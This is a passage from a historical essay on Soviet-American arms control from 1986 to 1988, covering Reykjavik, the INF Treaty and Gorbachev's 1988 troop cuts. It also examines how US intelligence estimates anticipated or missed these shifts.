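Perle and Weinberger had likewise expected a refusal in 1981, while Reagan seems to have liked the zero option for its own sake. Gorbachev now treated Akhromeyev's draft in much the same way as Reagan had treated the zero option. He had discovered in Geneva that Reagan really did want to abolish nuclear weapons, and he thought Reagan might agree to the plan. Grachev adds that by adopting a plan from the General Staff, Gorbachev trapped the military into supporting deep cuts. His foreign policy aide Anatoly Chernyaev later dismissed the plan as mainly military propaganda. But on 18 January 1986 Chernyaev wrote in his diary that Gorbachev seemed to have decided to end the arms race "at all costs", and the diary is better evidence of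 what people around Gorbachev thought at the time.

The two proposals also overlapped, since both governments had now publicly called for removing American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles from Europe. The Soviet proposal did not cover the SS-20s in Asia, and Kornienko soon told reporters that the offer depended on SDI.

The plan took Washington by surprise, and several of Reagan's senior advisers dismissed it. Kenneth Adelman, head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, called it "largely propaganda" in a memo published by the National Security Archive (2016). Weinberger advised Reagan to offer nothing new. Perle opposed even holding a meeting on the reply, because Reagan might then order his officials to draw up an abolition plan. Intelligence analysts were more careful and wrote that Gorbachev's ultimate objectives were still unclear.

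Reagan and George Shultz, who had replaced Haig as secretary of state, took the plan seriously. Reagan asked Nitze, "Why wait until the year 2000 to eliminate all nuclear weapons?" On 3 February he wrote in his diary that the two sides should work out the details, and that if the plan was a stunt, the Soviets would reveal it themselves. Gorbachev made the same argument in April when he asked visiting American congressmen why nobody tested his intentions by accepting.

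Most allied leaders were alarmed, and Thatcher wrote to Reagan that the plan was dangerous. Helmut Kohl, Schmidt's successor as West German chancellor, was almost alone among them in supporting both abolition and the removal of the missiles from Europe. The Japanese worried that a ban confined to Europe would leave the SS-20s in Asia. In his reply of 22 February, Reagan praised the goal of abolition, but his only new offer was to eliminate intermediate-range missiles worldwide by the end of 1989. Gorbachev thought Washington had dismissed his proposal, though the offer was close to the treaty he signed less than two years later.

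### Reykjavik

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station. Zubok writes that Gorbachev decided immediately afterwards to seek a breakthrough. That summer a group of Soviet military experts proposed giving up all the SS-20s in return for all the Pershings, and Gorbachev backed them against objections from the military establishment. In August Chervov abruptly asked Glitman whether Washington would accept leaving 100 missiles in Europe. Chervov also confirmed that Moscow would no longer count British and French weapons, which had been one of the hardest issues in the talks.

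On 15 September Gorbachev wrote to Reagan to suggest "a quick one-on-one meeting" in Iceland or London. American officials expected little from it:

- Shultz told Reagan on 2 October to expect preparations for a later summit in the United States, without any actual agreement.
- The State Department's briefing book allowed, at best, for a compromise on ballistic missile warheads somewhere between the American figure of 5,500 and the Soviet 6,400.
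- John Poindexter, the national security adviser, told Reagan that the best outcome would be a date for Gorbachev's American visit. His memo is in the Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron October 1986 (1)*, a file kept by Jack Matlock, the White House specialist on the Soviet Union, who drafted it.
- Stephen Sestanovich of the National Security Council staff expected Gorbachev to be "coy", so that Reagan would have to "smoke" him out.

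Outside government, *The Dangers of Overselling the Mini-Summit*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, warned that Gorbachev was merely repackaging old Soviet policies (Weinrod and Tsypkin 1986).

The best of these assessments was CIA's *Gorbachev's Position on the Eve of the Summit* (1986). It correctly judged that Gorbachev wanted arms control to hold down defence spending, that the Politburo gave him wide latitude, and that he would hold out for terms that blocked SDI. But it also judged that he was under little immediate economic pressure and would postpone his American visit rather than concede too much in Iceland.

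Gorbachev's preparations were far more ambitious. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) describes a meeting on 4 October at which he asked for a position with "breakthrough potential" and said several times that the ultimate goal was to liquidate nuclear weapons. Four days later he told the Politburo that he wanted no intermediate agreements, even if his full programme required concessions.

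When the two leaders met on 11 October, Gorbachev offered to halve strategic weapons, including the heavy Soviet missiles that had worried Washington since the 1970s, and to remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe. In return, he wanted both sides to promise not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty for ten years. Akhromeyev and Nitze led an all-night session of experts, who agreed in principle to the 50 per cent cuts. By the next day, the two sides had settled on no intermediate-range missiles in Europe and 100 warheads each elsewhere. Glitman had prepared for 100 missiles in Europe and had not expected zero.

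In the last session, Reagan suggested getting rid of all nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev replied, "We can do it." But he insisted that the United States keep SDI research in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan thought this would kill the programme, and the meeting ended without an agreement.

Reagan saw SDI as insurance for a disarmed world. He compared it to keeping gas masks after banning chemical weapons, and did so often enough that Gorbachev complained. Gorbachev feared that SDI would let the United States strike first and then block Soviet retaliation. Deep cuts made this fear more reasonable. In a hypothetical case, a defence that could stop 500 warheads would matter little against a retaliation of 5,000, but if cuts and a first strike left the Soviet Union with only 400, it could stop them all. Reagan offered to share the technology, and Gorbachev answered that the Americans would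 not even share milking machines. Georgi Arbatov, a Soviet adviser, told Nitze that the American position required "an exceptional level of trust".

The gap was fairly small by the end of the month. On 30 October Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, discussed allowing SDI tests in the air and at sites on the ground, though not in space. By then Reagan was about to lose much of his authority because of the Iran-Contra scandal, which involved secret arms sales to Iran. Zubok argues that Gorbachev could have had a successful summit by proposing a deal on intermediate-range missiles alone. That may be right, but the Defence Ministry had agreed to eliminate those missiles in Europe only as part of the package, so Gorbachev may not have felt free to offer this separately at the summit.

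### The view from Washington after the summit

Many observers thought Reykjavik had made a missile treaty harder to reach. In Time's *Was It All a Soviet Sting?*, one diplomat said of SDI, "Now it is relinked." The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that giving up ballistic missiles, as Reagan had proposed in Iceland, would require large increases in spending on conventional forces.

In a directive of 3 November, Reagan asked for a study of that idea, and Robert Gates, then acting head of the CIA, sent the White House a paper by the National Intelligence Council. Gates wrote in *Memorandum From Acting Director of Central Intelligence Gates to the President's Assistant* that the Soviets were highly unlikely to accept such a ban. The Council's analysts judged that Gorbachev was, for the moment, mainly playing a political game to stop SDI and the American build-up. They wrote that a Soviet military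 planner would probably see "practically zero" chance of arms control eliminating "whole classes of weapons".

The analysts were mainly answering a question about all ballistic missiles, which Moscow never gave up, so this judgment was not as bad as the INF Treaty makes it look. They may also have described the planners' opinion correctly, but they wrongly assumed that it would limit Gorbachev. They also argued that Soviet doctrine changed slowly, through debates, war games and exercises that could take a decade or more. By that measure, the General Staff studies of 1968 and 1972 had had plenty of time to take effect.

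The same paper reported that the proposed ban alarmed the allies. France strongly opposed a "denuclearized" Europe, and the analysts expected Britain to join in public criticism. West Germany might see the removal of all ballistic missiles as the start of an American withdrawal from Western Europe, and then look to France for protection or seek a new accommodation with the East.

### Dropping the link to SDI

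In early February 1987 the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, sent Kissinger and other prominent figures to Moscow. Akhromeyev told them he doubted that the Geneva talks would make progress in Reagan's last two years. They replied that there would be no progress while Moscow insisted on its package. Around the same time the Sovietologist Dimitri Simes argued in *Gorbachev's New Foreign Policy* that a leader who needed support for economic reform could not afford to look soft abroad. He wrote that nothing in Gorbachev's career suggested a willingness to take such a risk. Glitman said he had been confident that Moscow would have to drop the package because it was so unpopular, but he was recalling this after the event.

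On 25 February Alexander Yakovlev, a reformist ally of Gorbachev, sent him a long memo on the visit. The National Security Archive (2019) calls it the most powerful single argument for "untying the package". Yakovlev wrote mainly about American politics and hardly mentioned Soviet security. He argued that Iran-Contra had weakened Reagan, the right wing was strong, and only a major new initiative could produce a treaty before Reagan's term ended. The timing also suited Moscow because it was about to resume nuclear testing, which would damage its image in Europe.

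The Politburo made the decision the next day. Its minutes, in the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987), show Gorbachev complaining that the Geneva talks were "coming to a dead end". Gromyko suggested taking the SS-20s out of the package and admitted that this would be a step backwards. Gorbachev had probably arranged the outcome beforehand. Everyone present spoke in favour, including the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, who later attacked the concessions. Gorbachev announced the change on 28 February.

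Fear of SDI had been fading for some time. Gorbachev had told the Politburo in March 1986 that perhaps "we should just stop being afraid" of it, and scientists such as Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev did not believe it would work. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had just returned from internal exile, also called for a separate missile treaty at a Moscow forum that winter. Some writers credit his speech with the change, but the internal documents indicate that Yakovlev played a larger part.

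### From Europe to the whole world

The agreement at Reykjavik left out missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 km. The Soviet Union had them and the United States did not, so Shultz went to Moscow in April 1987 to demand equality. By Glitman's account, Gorbachev first offered to freeze these missiles, then to remove them from Europe and keep some elsewhere, and finally to eliminate them worldwide. This was one of the largest steps in the talks, but neither government yet treated it as settled. Shultz had no authority to accept and said he would have to consult the allies. Two days later Gorbachev told the Politburo that the conversation had been "good but empty".

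NATO now had to accept this second zero or deploy new missiles. Both choices were awkward for West Germany, since many of the nuclear weapons with even shorter ranges would land on German soil in a war. Glitman recalled that the Germans agonized over the decision. By June, according to the National Security Archive, Kohl was the leader most in favour of the second zero and Thatcher the most doubtful. NATO endorsed the "double zero" on 12 June.

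West Germany also owned older Pershing IA missiles, for which the United States held the warheads. After Reagan privately appealed to him, Kohl promised on 26 August to scrap them once the superpowers had destroyed theirs.

The main dispute in Moscow was over the SS-23, or Oka, a modern missile that the Soviet military had only recently deployed. Its tested range of 400 km put it outside the treaty's limits, but Shultz insisted on including it. Gorbachev and Shevardnadze agreed to this on 13 and 14 April without involving the military. Akhromeyev normally attended such meetings, but this time he joined only after they had made the concession, and nobody told him about it. The next day's press reports made it look as if he had been there throughout. Sokolov called the concession a "state crime".

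On 28 May, Mathias Rust, a young West German amateur pilot, flew a small plane across Soviet airspace and landed in central Moscow. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov and begin a purge of the high command. The Soviet Union eventually destroyed 239 Okas.

The concession may have been less generous than it looked. Savranskaya and Blanton found papers from October 1987 that put the real range of a modified version of the missile at up to 600 km. The drafters advised against telling the Americans. If they were right about the range, Shultz was entitled to what he demanded, although he probably could not have proved it.

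The 100 warheads in Soviet Asia were the last large exception. Glitman had been telling his Soviet counterpart that Moscow could hardly seek better relations with Asian countries while aiming missiles at them. On 22 July Gorbachev announced in an Indonesian newspaper, *Merdeka*, that he would give up these warheads too. Glitman thought this contradiction had forced the change. It surely helped, but Gorbachev also told the Politburo that the double zero would "deliver a blow" to the German Pershings. A total ban was also easier to verify, as American officials had argued since 1981.

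### Inspectors

Verification had long seemed impossible to agree on, and Reagan told Gorbachev at Reykjavik that it would probably be among the hardest subjects. But at talks in Stockholm earlier in 1986, the Soviet Union had accepted on-site inspection of conventional forces for the first time. Akhromeyev and other commanders resisted inspection but gave way under political pressure.

In March 1987 the negotiators discussed the principle of inspection at "any time and place". To the Americans' surprise, Moscow accepted it and was willing to go further than they were. When Shultz raised verification in April, Gorbachev offered a more thorough system than the Americans were ready for. During talks on strategic weapons at the Washington summit in December, Akhromeyev offered to let inspectors count the bombs on each bomber, and Nitze answered, "We cannot agree to that."

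Some Americans had perhaps asked for intrusive inspection expecting Moscow to refuse, much as others had done with the zero option. The negotiators still had many details to settle. According to Staples, one of the last was continuous monitoring at factory gates, which became an issue because stages of the SS-20 resembled those of the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty did not ban.

### The last weeks

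By the autumn most of the obstacles were gone. Weinberger wanted to keep some intermediate-range missiles with non-nuclear warheads, and Reagan overruled him. In October Gorbachev declined to set a summit date because he also wanted progress on START, but a week later he agreed to come to Washington in early December.

On 24 November, two weeks before the signing, Gates sent senior officials a memo on Gorbachev's long-term plans. He expected the reforms to give Moscow a "breathing space" before a further increase in its military power, and Gorbachev to agree only to reductions that protected existing Soviet advantages. The National Security Archive says he got Gorbachev "almost completely wrong". That is fair on reductions, because under the treaty the Soviet Union would destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. His "breathing space" prediction was more reasonable, because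 Gorbachev had been assuring the Soviet military that he would protect its budget. State Department analysts did better four days later, but they also missed some of the proposals Gorbachev brought to Washington, including one on conventional forces.

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987. Nixon, Kissinger and Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, attacked it for taking nuclear weapons out of Europe while leaving the Soviet lead in conventional arms intact.

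### Why Moscow moved

Historians can only partly test the rival explanations against Soviet documents. Many of the notes of Politburo meetings come from Chernyaev, who supported Gorbachev's policy, and the General Staff's archives remain closed.

Economic strain gave Gorbachev a reason to seek calmer relations with Washington. Before Reykjavik he told his colleagues that another round of the arms race was beyond Soviet capabilities and that "we will lose it". But he said this while trying to win their support for large concessions, and after the summit he promised to leave defence allocations alone. Soviet designers thought they could counter SDI for about a tenth of its cost to the Americans. Zubok finds serious budget pressure only by the end of 1988, a year after the treaty. The treaty probably saved little money at first, because the missiles already existed and the Oka missiles were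 expensive to destroy.

Staples gives the main credit to American persistence and allied solidarity over the deployments. Good Soviet evidence supports part of this. In a session preparing for one of the summits, Gorbachev called the Pershing II "a gun pressed to our temple", so he did not invent the fear later for his memoirs. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker (2021), in *The INF Treaty of 1987*, report that Moscow put the missile's flight time at five to eight minutes, while NATO's experts calculated 15 to 20. The Soviet military badly wanted the missile removed, and it supported the treaty despite the unequal numbers and its anger over the Oka. But the Soviets had first responded to the missiles by leaving the talks and building more bases, and Dobrynin thought Reagan's belligerence had backfired.

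Shevardnadze later said that Chernobyl "tore the blindfold from our eyes". But the accident can explain only so much, because Gorbachev had announced the abolition plan three months before the explosion and Akhromeyev's staff had drafted it the previous summer. Chernobyl seems to have strengthened a view Gorbachev already held. In a closed speech to Soviet diplomats in late May 1986, he called peace "the value above anything" and said that nobody could win the arms race. The accident also discredited official secrecy, which may have made inspectors easier to accept, though none of these documents shows that directly.

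Reagan's wish to abolish nuclear weapons mattered most at the start. The General Staff held its plan back until he and Gorbachev had met, and Gorbachev approved it partly because he thought Reagan might accept. The influence of Reagan's wish is harder to find later. Gorbachev believed that Washington had dismissed the plan, and Reagan's attachment to SDI blocked the larger bargain at Reykjavik. By February 1987 Yakovlev was interested mainly in how little time Reagan had left in office. On the American side, however, Reagan kept the zero option when some advisers would have abandoned it. War on the Rocks credits the treaty jointly to his ambition, Nitze's skill with the bureaucracy and Gorbachev's aims.

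Savranskaya and Blanton put more weight on personal contact. In *The Last Superpower Summits*, presented by the National Security Archive (2017), they argue that the meetings taught each side to feel less threatened by the other. Gorbachev's statements after Reykjavik give mixed support. On the flight home he said he was more optimistic and understood that Reagan was not completely free to decide. Two days later he told the Politburo that Reagan had a "caveman outlook", although he may have said this for the hardliners' benefit. Thatcher seems to have influenced him in March 1987, when she explained how threatening Soviet forces looked from Western Europe. He repeated her point in several Politburo discussions.

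The best-documented case is the visit by Kissinger's group, because Yakovlev's memo about it came one day before the Politburo dropped the link to SDI, and Gorbachev and Shevardnadze followed its arguments closely. The visitors supplied mostly information about American politics, which did not require much trust.

Chernenko faced the same Pershings and weak economy but made no comparable offer, so they cannot explain the timing by themselves. Zubok gives most weight to Gorbachev's reforming ideology and his almost utopian belief in disarmament. That fits the timing and Gorbachev's willingness to give up more than he received. It explains less well why the first treaty covered intermediate-range missiles, when he most wanted to halve the strategic arsenals. An explanation of that probably has to include the Pershings.

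## 1988: the troop cuts that US intelligence did not expect

Critics of the INF Treaty had complained that it did not reduce the Soviet lead in conventional weapons. New talks on conventional forces in Europe were due to open early in 1989, so during 1988 American analysts had to judge how much of that lead Moscow would give up and what it would want in return.

The US intelligence agencies had just done well on a related question. In a Special Estimate of March 1988 on Afghanistan, CIA's *USSR* (1988), they judged that Gorbachev had firmly decided to withdraw and would start that year, with or without an agreement. They put the odds of a delay or reversal at "perhaps less than one in five". The last Soviet troops left in February 1989. Gorbachev had already said publicly that he wanted to leave, which made the forecast easier. Still, it shows that the agencies could predict a Soviet retreat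 and were willing to put a number on their doubts.

### The Special Estimate of November

Eight organisations took part in the Special Estimate *Soviet Policy During the Next Phase of Arms Control in Europe* (SNIE 11-16-88CX): the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency, the State Department's intelligence bureau and the intelligence staffs of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps. They used information available up to 17 November 1988, less than three weeks before Gorbachev spoke at the United Nations.

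In the key judgments, which CIA later released, the analysts listed several reasons for Moscow to want smaller armies. Cuts could slow NATO's modernisation, improve the Soviet Union's image and make it politically easier to move money from defence to the civilian economy. But the analysts thought the Soviets would want NATO to make cuts in return, to preserve the military balance. They added that an agreement acceptable to Moscow "could take years—and might not even be possible".

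They did allow for some unilateral steps. They wrote that Moscow could make large political gains at tolerable risk by withdrawing some of its forces from Eastern Europe, especially if it withdrew all of those in Hungary, but that the evidence was too thin to predict with confidence whether or when it would do so. They thought it possible but unlikely that Moscow would also remove some short-range missile launchers. It might also present a reorganisation of its ground forces as a reduction, when the real purpose was to prepare them for a long conventional war.

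The analysts were vague about the kind of step Gorbachev was about to take, but much firmer about NATO's existing offer. By their figures, it would have required the Warsaw Pact to give up about 25,000 tanks and NATO about 900. They wrote that the Pact "will not accept" this. Two years later, the Soviet Union agreed to the CFE Treaty, which gave both alliances the same ceiling on tanks.

### Gorbachev's change of plan

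For most of 1988 the agencies were right about Soviet preferences. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that the idea of cutting 500,000 troops was circulating in Moscow by June, when Georgi Arbatov sent Gorbachev a memo on the next steps in arms control. Arbatov also cautiously suggested that a unilateral cut in tanks might impress the Europeans. But the leadership still saw the troop cuts as part of a mutual deal.

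Gorbachev had hoped to sign START with Reagan that year. When the talks stalled and American attention turned to the election, his advisers looked for a way to keep up the momentum with the next president. In September Dobrynin proposed a speech at the United Nations, combined with an early meeting with whoever won. In late October Gorbachev decided to use the speech to announce deep cuts to Soviet forces in Europe without asking for anything in return. He called the speech "Fulton in reverse", after the American town where Winston Churchill had given his Iron Curtain speech in 1946.

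Gorbachev told the full Politburo about the cuts on 3 November. The new defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, was there, and Chernyaev noted in his diary that Gorbachev was clearly nervous. Gorbachev spoke at length about the cost of the armed forces, mentioned only at the end that the cuts would be unilateral, and never gave the numbers. Even the Soviet ambassador in Washington, who was helping to arrange the meeting with Reagan and Bush, apparently did not know what would be in the speech.

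Given this secrecy, nobody could reasonably have expected the Estimate to contain the figure of 500,000. The decision was about three weeks old when the agencies stopped taking in new information, and most of the Politburo did not know how many troops would be cut. But the agencies could still have said that a large unilateral cut was possible and estimated how likely it was, as they had done for a reversal in Afghanistan.

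On 7 December, in *Speech to the United Nations, 1988*, Gorbachev (1988) promised to cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000, about a tenth, within two years. He would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them by 1991. He would also withdraw assault landing troops and units trained to cross rivers under fire, which mattered because an army needs them mainly to attack. He promised to give up 10,000 tanks without asking for anything in return. That was 40 per cent of the roughly 25,000 tanks that, according to the Estimate, the Pact would refuse to trade for 900.

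### The hearing

The Senate's intelligence committee had scheduled a closed hearing on the Soviet Union for the same morning. *Soviet Task Force* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 1988), the transcript, shows that the hearing began at 10:50 with one senator present, Bill Bradley of New Jersey. The witnesses were Douglas MacEachin, head of the CIA's Office of Soviet Analysis; his deputy, Paul Ericson; and Robert Blackwell, the national intelligence officer for the Soviet Union, whose job included directing Estimates.

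MacEachin began with a rumour that Gorbachev was about to announce a unilateral cut of about a million men, twice the size of the real cut. He thought it might be a "plausible but totally unfounded story" that had grown out of changes in the Soviet high command, but added that, having watched Gorbachev, he would not rule anything out. The National Security Archive quotes the first remark as evidence that he disparaged the idea of large cuts, but unfairly omits the second.

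Blackwell went down the hall to watch part of the speech on television. A news bulletin later reached the room, and MacEachin read out the figure of 500,000 troops. John Despres, a committee aide, said at once that most of the cut could easily come from East Asia, where it would not help NATO. "Don't bet on that," Blackwell replied. MacEachin soon pointed out that somebody present had disparaged the cut within minutes of hearing of it.

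He then said, with unusual frankness, that he did not believe anyone inside or outside government had in 1984 described the events of the next four years "even as a remote possibility". That is slightly too strong, because the agencies' own Estimate of August 1983 had raised the possibility of a larger reorientation after the next succession, and Brown had picked out Gorbachev as a promising candidate. But neither had described anything like unilateral cuts.

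MacEachin said the CIA had never really studied the Soviet Union as a country where pressure for political transformation might be building. If such a study had existed, he could not have published it without people calling for his head, and he would not have wanted to anyway. Anyone who had forecast a cut of 500,000 troops a week earlier would have been told they were "crazy". His analysts had struggled to get "air space" even for a unilateral cut of 50,000 to 60,000. Blackwell confirmed that until the day before, the agencies had disagreed about whether Moscow would make any significant cut, even 20,000, without something in return.

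MacEachin said he had seen evidence since the summer of a specific cut in Eastern Europe, and his figure of 50,000 to 60,000 probably referred to that. Gorbachev announced in his speech that 50,000 troops would leave Eastern Europe. If MacEachin's figure did refer to that region, the forecast that the CIA had struggled to get into print was about right for the troops stationed there. It missed the cut of another 450,000 men, along with the cuts in tanks and guns.

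MacEachin also mentioned a quick exercise in which five or six academics considered what might happen to Gorbachev. They gave a 25 per cent chance that he would consolidate his power and carry out his programme, a 45 per cent chance that he would have to accommodate his opponents, and a 30 per cent chance that a political change would remove him within the next few years.

These figures are more useful than most of the prose in the Estimates, but they are still hard to score because "the next few years" has no clear end. Gorbachev lost office in December 1991, three years later. If that falls within the period, the 30 per cent forecast of his removal has a Brier score of 0.49. If the period ended in 1990, the score is 0.09. The academics also gave no forecast about weapons, but they saw a 75 per cent chance that opponents would either constrain Gorbachev or bring him down. A leader in that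 position might have been expected to avoid angering the army, which may be why a bold military concession looked unlikely.

### How an agreed estimate loses its unusual forecasts

A National Intelligence Estimate has to be acceptable to several agencies with different views. CIA's *Analyzing Soviet Politics and Foreign Policy* explains that the national intelligence officers who directed Estimates after 1973 had no drafting staff of their own and no regular review by a board of colleagues. They depended on what the agencies would sign. If one agency expects Moscow to withdraw 50,000 troops and another doubts it will withdraw any, both can accept a sentence saying the evidence is insufficient to predict whether or when a withdrawal will come. The November Estimate contained a sentence very close to that.

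Mild doubts at each of the eight organisations could be enough to block most unusual forecasts, even if none of the eight were especially closed-minded. Suppose, as an invented example, that each organisation independently has an 80 per cent chance of accepting such a forecast. The chance that all eight accept it is 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent. The true figure could be higher or lower, because real reviewers influence one another and an agency that loses the argument can sometimes add a dissent.

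Analysts could also predict that Moscow would go on as before without a secret source, but to predict a large unilateral cut they needed one inside the small group around Gorbachev, and even then they might not have been believed. MacEachin told Bradley that if a reliable source with access had reported the coming cut, the CIA would have passed the report on, but its comments would have been "heavily caveated". The arguments against the report would have rested on presumptions about how the Soviets behaved. He knew one reviewer who attacked every military paper he was sent and, when he ran out of objections, dismissed the evidence as Soviet disinformation.

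Analysts could also face personal criticism for an unwelcome judgment. CIA analysts had concluded that the Warsaw Pact could not go to war within 48 hours, although NATO assumed it could. One carelessly worded sentence in the study, which said that Soviet forces were in one respect less ready than before, "caused a furor in two continents". For a year afterwards, officials from allied intelligence services took MacEachin aside to ask when he would drop this "silly position". Analysts spent weeks polishing and defending their wording, a process that Blackwell called "Talmudic".

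Forecasting unlikely events is particularly unattractive to analysts under these conditions. Most of the events they warn about will not happen, even if the warnings are well calibrated, and each false alarm can damage the analyst's reputation. Leaving out a warning that would have come true does much less damage, because colleagues at the other agencies will have left it out too.

Readers did little to correct this. According to the CIA history, an internal study in 1977 found that recipients of Estimates had little interest in specific predictions of events such as coups. MacEachin complained to Bradley in 1988 that policymakers said they wanted the long view but really wanted to know about next week and the next six months.

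MacEachin thought hostile scrutiny had improved his office's work, because it forced analysts to find firmer evidence and choose their words carefully. Review also stops many forecasts that are unusual and wrong. Nobody has counted how many foolish predictions it kept out of print in these years, so a single famous omission cannot show that it did more harm than good.

It did allow some bold judgments. In the November 1987 Estimate *Whither Gorbachev*, the agencies predicted profound changes in Soviet foreign policy and less reliance on military intimidation. William Odom, the director of the National Security Agency, disagreed so strongly that the key judgments included his dissent. He argued that Gorbachev wanted to revive the Communist Party rather than reform society, and that the Soviet Union would become a greater challenge to the United States. A year later Blackwell told Bradley that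 the Estimate had gone as far as the agencies were willing to go, and that it was already too conservative.

As a remedy, Blackwell was planning an Estimate on Soviet strategy towards the West that would set out how much the agencies disagreed, rather than seek agreement where there was none. It appeared in April 1989 with a section headed "Disagreements" in the main text. Fischer (1999), in *At Cold War's End*, a collection of declassified Estimates, describes this as unusual because dissents normally went into footnotes. Some analysts saw Gorbachev's policies as a way to gain breathing space before Moscow returned to its old behaviour, while others saw a fundamental rethinking of Soviet interests. The section gave no probabilities, but it showed readers that a lasting change was a serious possibility.

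### The case for the Office of Soviet Analysis

In *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union* (1996), MacEachin replied to critics who said the agency had missed the Soviet decline. He had run the Office of Soviet Analysis from 1984 to March 1989, so he was defending his own work, and he chose which passages to reprint. But the passages come from papers written before the events, so they are much better evidence than his memory would be.

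One of his early pieces of evidence on military spending is a memo from April 1986. The agencies were about to issue an Estimate that projected the growth of Soviet strategic nuclear forces, and MacEachin's analysts calculated the cost of these forces. Even the low projection required spending on new strategic weapons to rise by 11 per cent a year, or nearly 70 per cent in five years. The high projection required 13 per cent a year. The Soviet Union had come close to these rates only once, from 1966 to 1970, when this spending grew by 10 per cent a year from a much smaller base, and the economy was growing more than twice as fast as anyone now expected.

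The analysts concluded that such a build-up would ruin Gorbachev's plan to modernise industry unless he made large cuts in conventional forces. They tried to have this recorded as a dissent in the 1986 Estimate, but it went out without it. Odom's dissent did appear in 1987. Two cases are too few to show that sceptics of Gorbachev got easier treatment, though the contrast fits MacEachin's complaint.

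The dissent was well reasoned, and a forecaster could have taken it further. If Gorbachev meant what he said about the economy, he had to find savings in the military budget. A year later, *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987) made much the same connection, arguing that he sought "breathing room" for his domestic goals through a more flexible foreign policy and more ambitious arms control. But both papers were mainly about why Moscow would want to restrain the arms race, which a government can do by building fewer new weapons or by negotiating, without disbanding existing divisions.

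The strongest evidence is a June 1988 paper on Soviet national security policy. It described a debate in Moscow about how much defence was enough, in which some civilian specialists argued for unilateral reductions and military officers objected. According to the paper, the poor results of industrial modernisation created "powerful incentives" for at least a short-term cut in weapons purchases, and perhaps in the size of the forces. The analysts saw "a good chance" that Gorbachev would turn to unilateral defence cuts by the end of the decade, and he did so six months after the paper.

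This forecast was a success, with a deadline and a clear direction, but it was weaker than MacEachin made it sound. He described the paper as forecasting a "significant" cut in spending and a "sizable" one in forces, but the passages he reprinted don't specify the size of either cut. A few lines before the forecast, the same paper predicted continued "high but flat or slowly growing defense spending". One reader could also take "a good chance" to mean 40 per cent and another 70 per cent, which would give Brier scores of 0.36 and 0.09.

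His office came close again in an assessment of Gorbachev's shake-up of the party leadership that September. According to the National Security Archive, the CIA wrote it before the UN speech, although it is dated December 1988. The analysts thought, correctly, that Gorbachev now had more freedom in foreign policy, and that he might make "bold—possibly unilateral—moves". Blackwell made the same connection at the hearing when he said a large cut would reflect Gorbachev's stronger position after September.

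Together, these papers show that the office had some idea of what was coming. They are weaker evidence of foresight in the American intelligence system as a whole. The CIA took part in the November Estimate, but by then the "good chance" in the June paper had become only a possible withdrawal from Hungary, on which the evidence was insufficient. This may be partly because the June paper covered Soviet defence as a whole, while the Estimate covered negotiations in Europe. But Blackwell's account of the quarrel between the agencies makes it likely that their need to agree mattered too.

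MacEachin's testimony also limits his later defence. In 1988 he said that his agency had never really studied the potential for political transformation. In 1996 he listed papers going back to the 1970s that warned of economic decline, public discontent and eventual political confrontation. Both statements can be true, because someone can document a country's troubles for years without imagining that its leader will respond by giving up tanks. His testimony deserves more weight on the narrower question of the troop cut, because he spoke in private on the day of the announcement and admitted that he would not have published such a forecast. Even then, he had some reason to blame the political climate for his office's caution.

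### Doubts after the speech

People still disagreed about Gorbachev after the announcement. The New York Times compared the speech to Woodrow Wilson's Fourteen Points, and Andrew Goodpaster, a former NATO commander, called the troop cuts the most significant step since the alliance was founded. Military officials were less enthusiastic. The Los Angeles Times' *Skeptical U.S. Aides Ponder Kremlin 'Gift' of Troop Cut* quoted a Pentagon analyst who welcomed the removal of six divisions but called it "a wart on a pickle". Fred Ikle, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post, said, "This isn't hard evidence yet. This is a speech." Others worried that the cuts would persuade the allies to spend less on defence.

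Some of these doubts were sensible. Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, thought the size of the cuts mattered less than whether Soviet forces lost their ability to attack. In the Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* (1988), Jay Kosminsky asked whether the 500,000 would be combat troops or construction workers, and whether the tanks leaving Eastern Europe would be destroyed or only moved further back. He calculated that the Warsaw Pact would still have twice as many tanks as NATO. He took the speech as an admission that the Soviet Union had far more forces than it needed to defend itself, and wanted the West to press for more cuts.

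The cut was larger than the Pentagon analyst's "wart" suggested. *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*, a Los Angeles Times commentary published in January, used figures from the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, which listed 14 Soviet tank divisions in Eastern Europe. Removing six would cut the tank divisions by more than 40 per cent, although only about a tenth of the troops would leave. The change was greater than the troop numbers suggested because tank divisions would lead any invasion of Western Europe.

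Official analysts changed their views more slowly. In that December's Estimate of Soviet strategic forces, released by the CIA, the agencies acknowledged "considerable ferment" in Soviet thinking about security but gave more weight to what Moscow was still spending and buying. They concluded in another Estimate, issued just after the speech, that Gorbachev's economic troubles gave the West "considerable leverage" in arms talks. Fischer points out that they saw this as a chance for small gains in bargaining and did not consider that the arms race itself might end.

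MacEachin had heard about this problem some months before the speech, when an academic specialist told him over lunch that whenever Gorbachev passed a test, analysts announced that the real test was still to come. The specialist asked when they would say he had passed: "When he abolishes the armed forces?" The complaint was fair about people who never said in advance what would change their minds. Aspin and Kosminsky had at least named things that inspectors or satellites could check.

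Brent Scowcroft, Bush's choice for national security adviser, was among the least impressed. He later wrote that the speech had created optimism with "a largely rhetorical flourish", and he feared that an early summit would weaken Western resolve. Paul Nitze was in Rome on the day of the speech, telling Italian ministers that he doubted talks on conventional forces would be easy or quick. In New York, Gorbachev went straight from the United Nations to lunch with Reagan and Bush on Governors Island. Reagan said he had received a brief report on the speech and it all sounded good to him. Bush remarked that the hall had been full and said he would need a little time to review the issues.

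## 1989 to 1991: the delayed START treaty, the European force cuts and the reciprocal withdrawals

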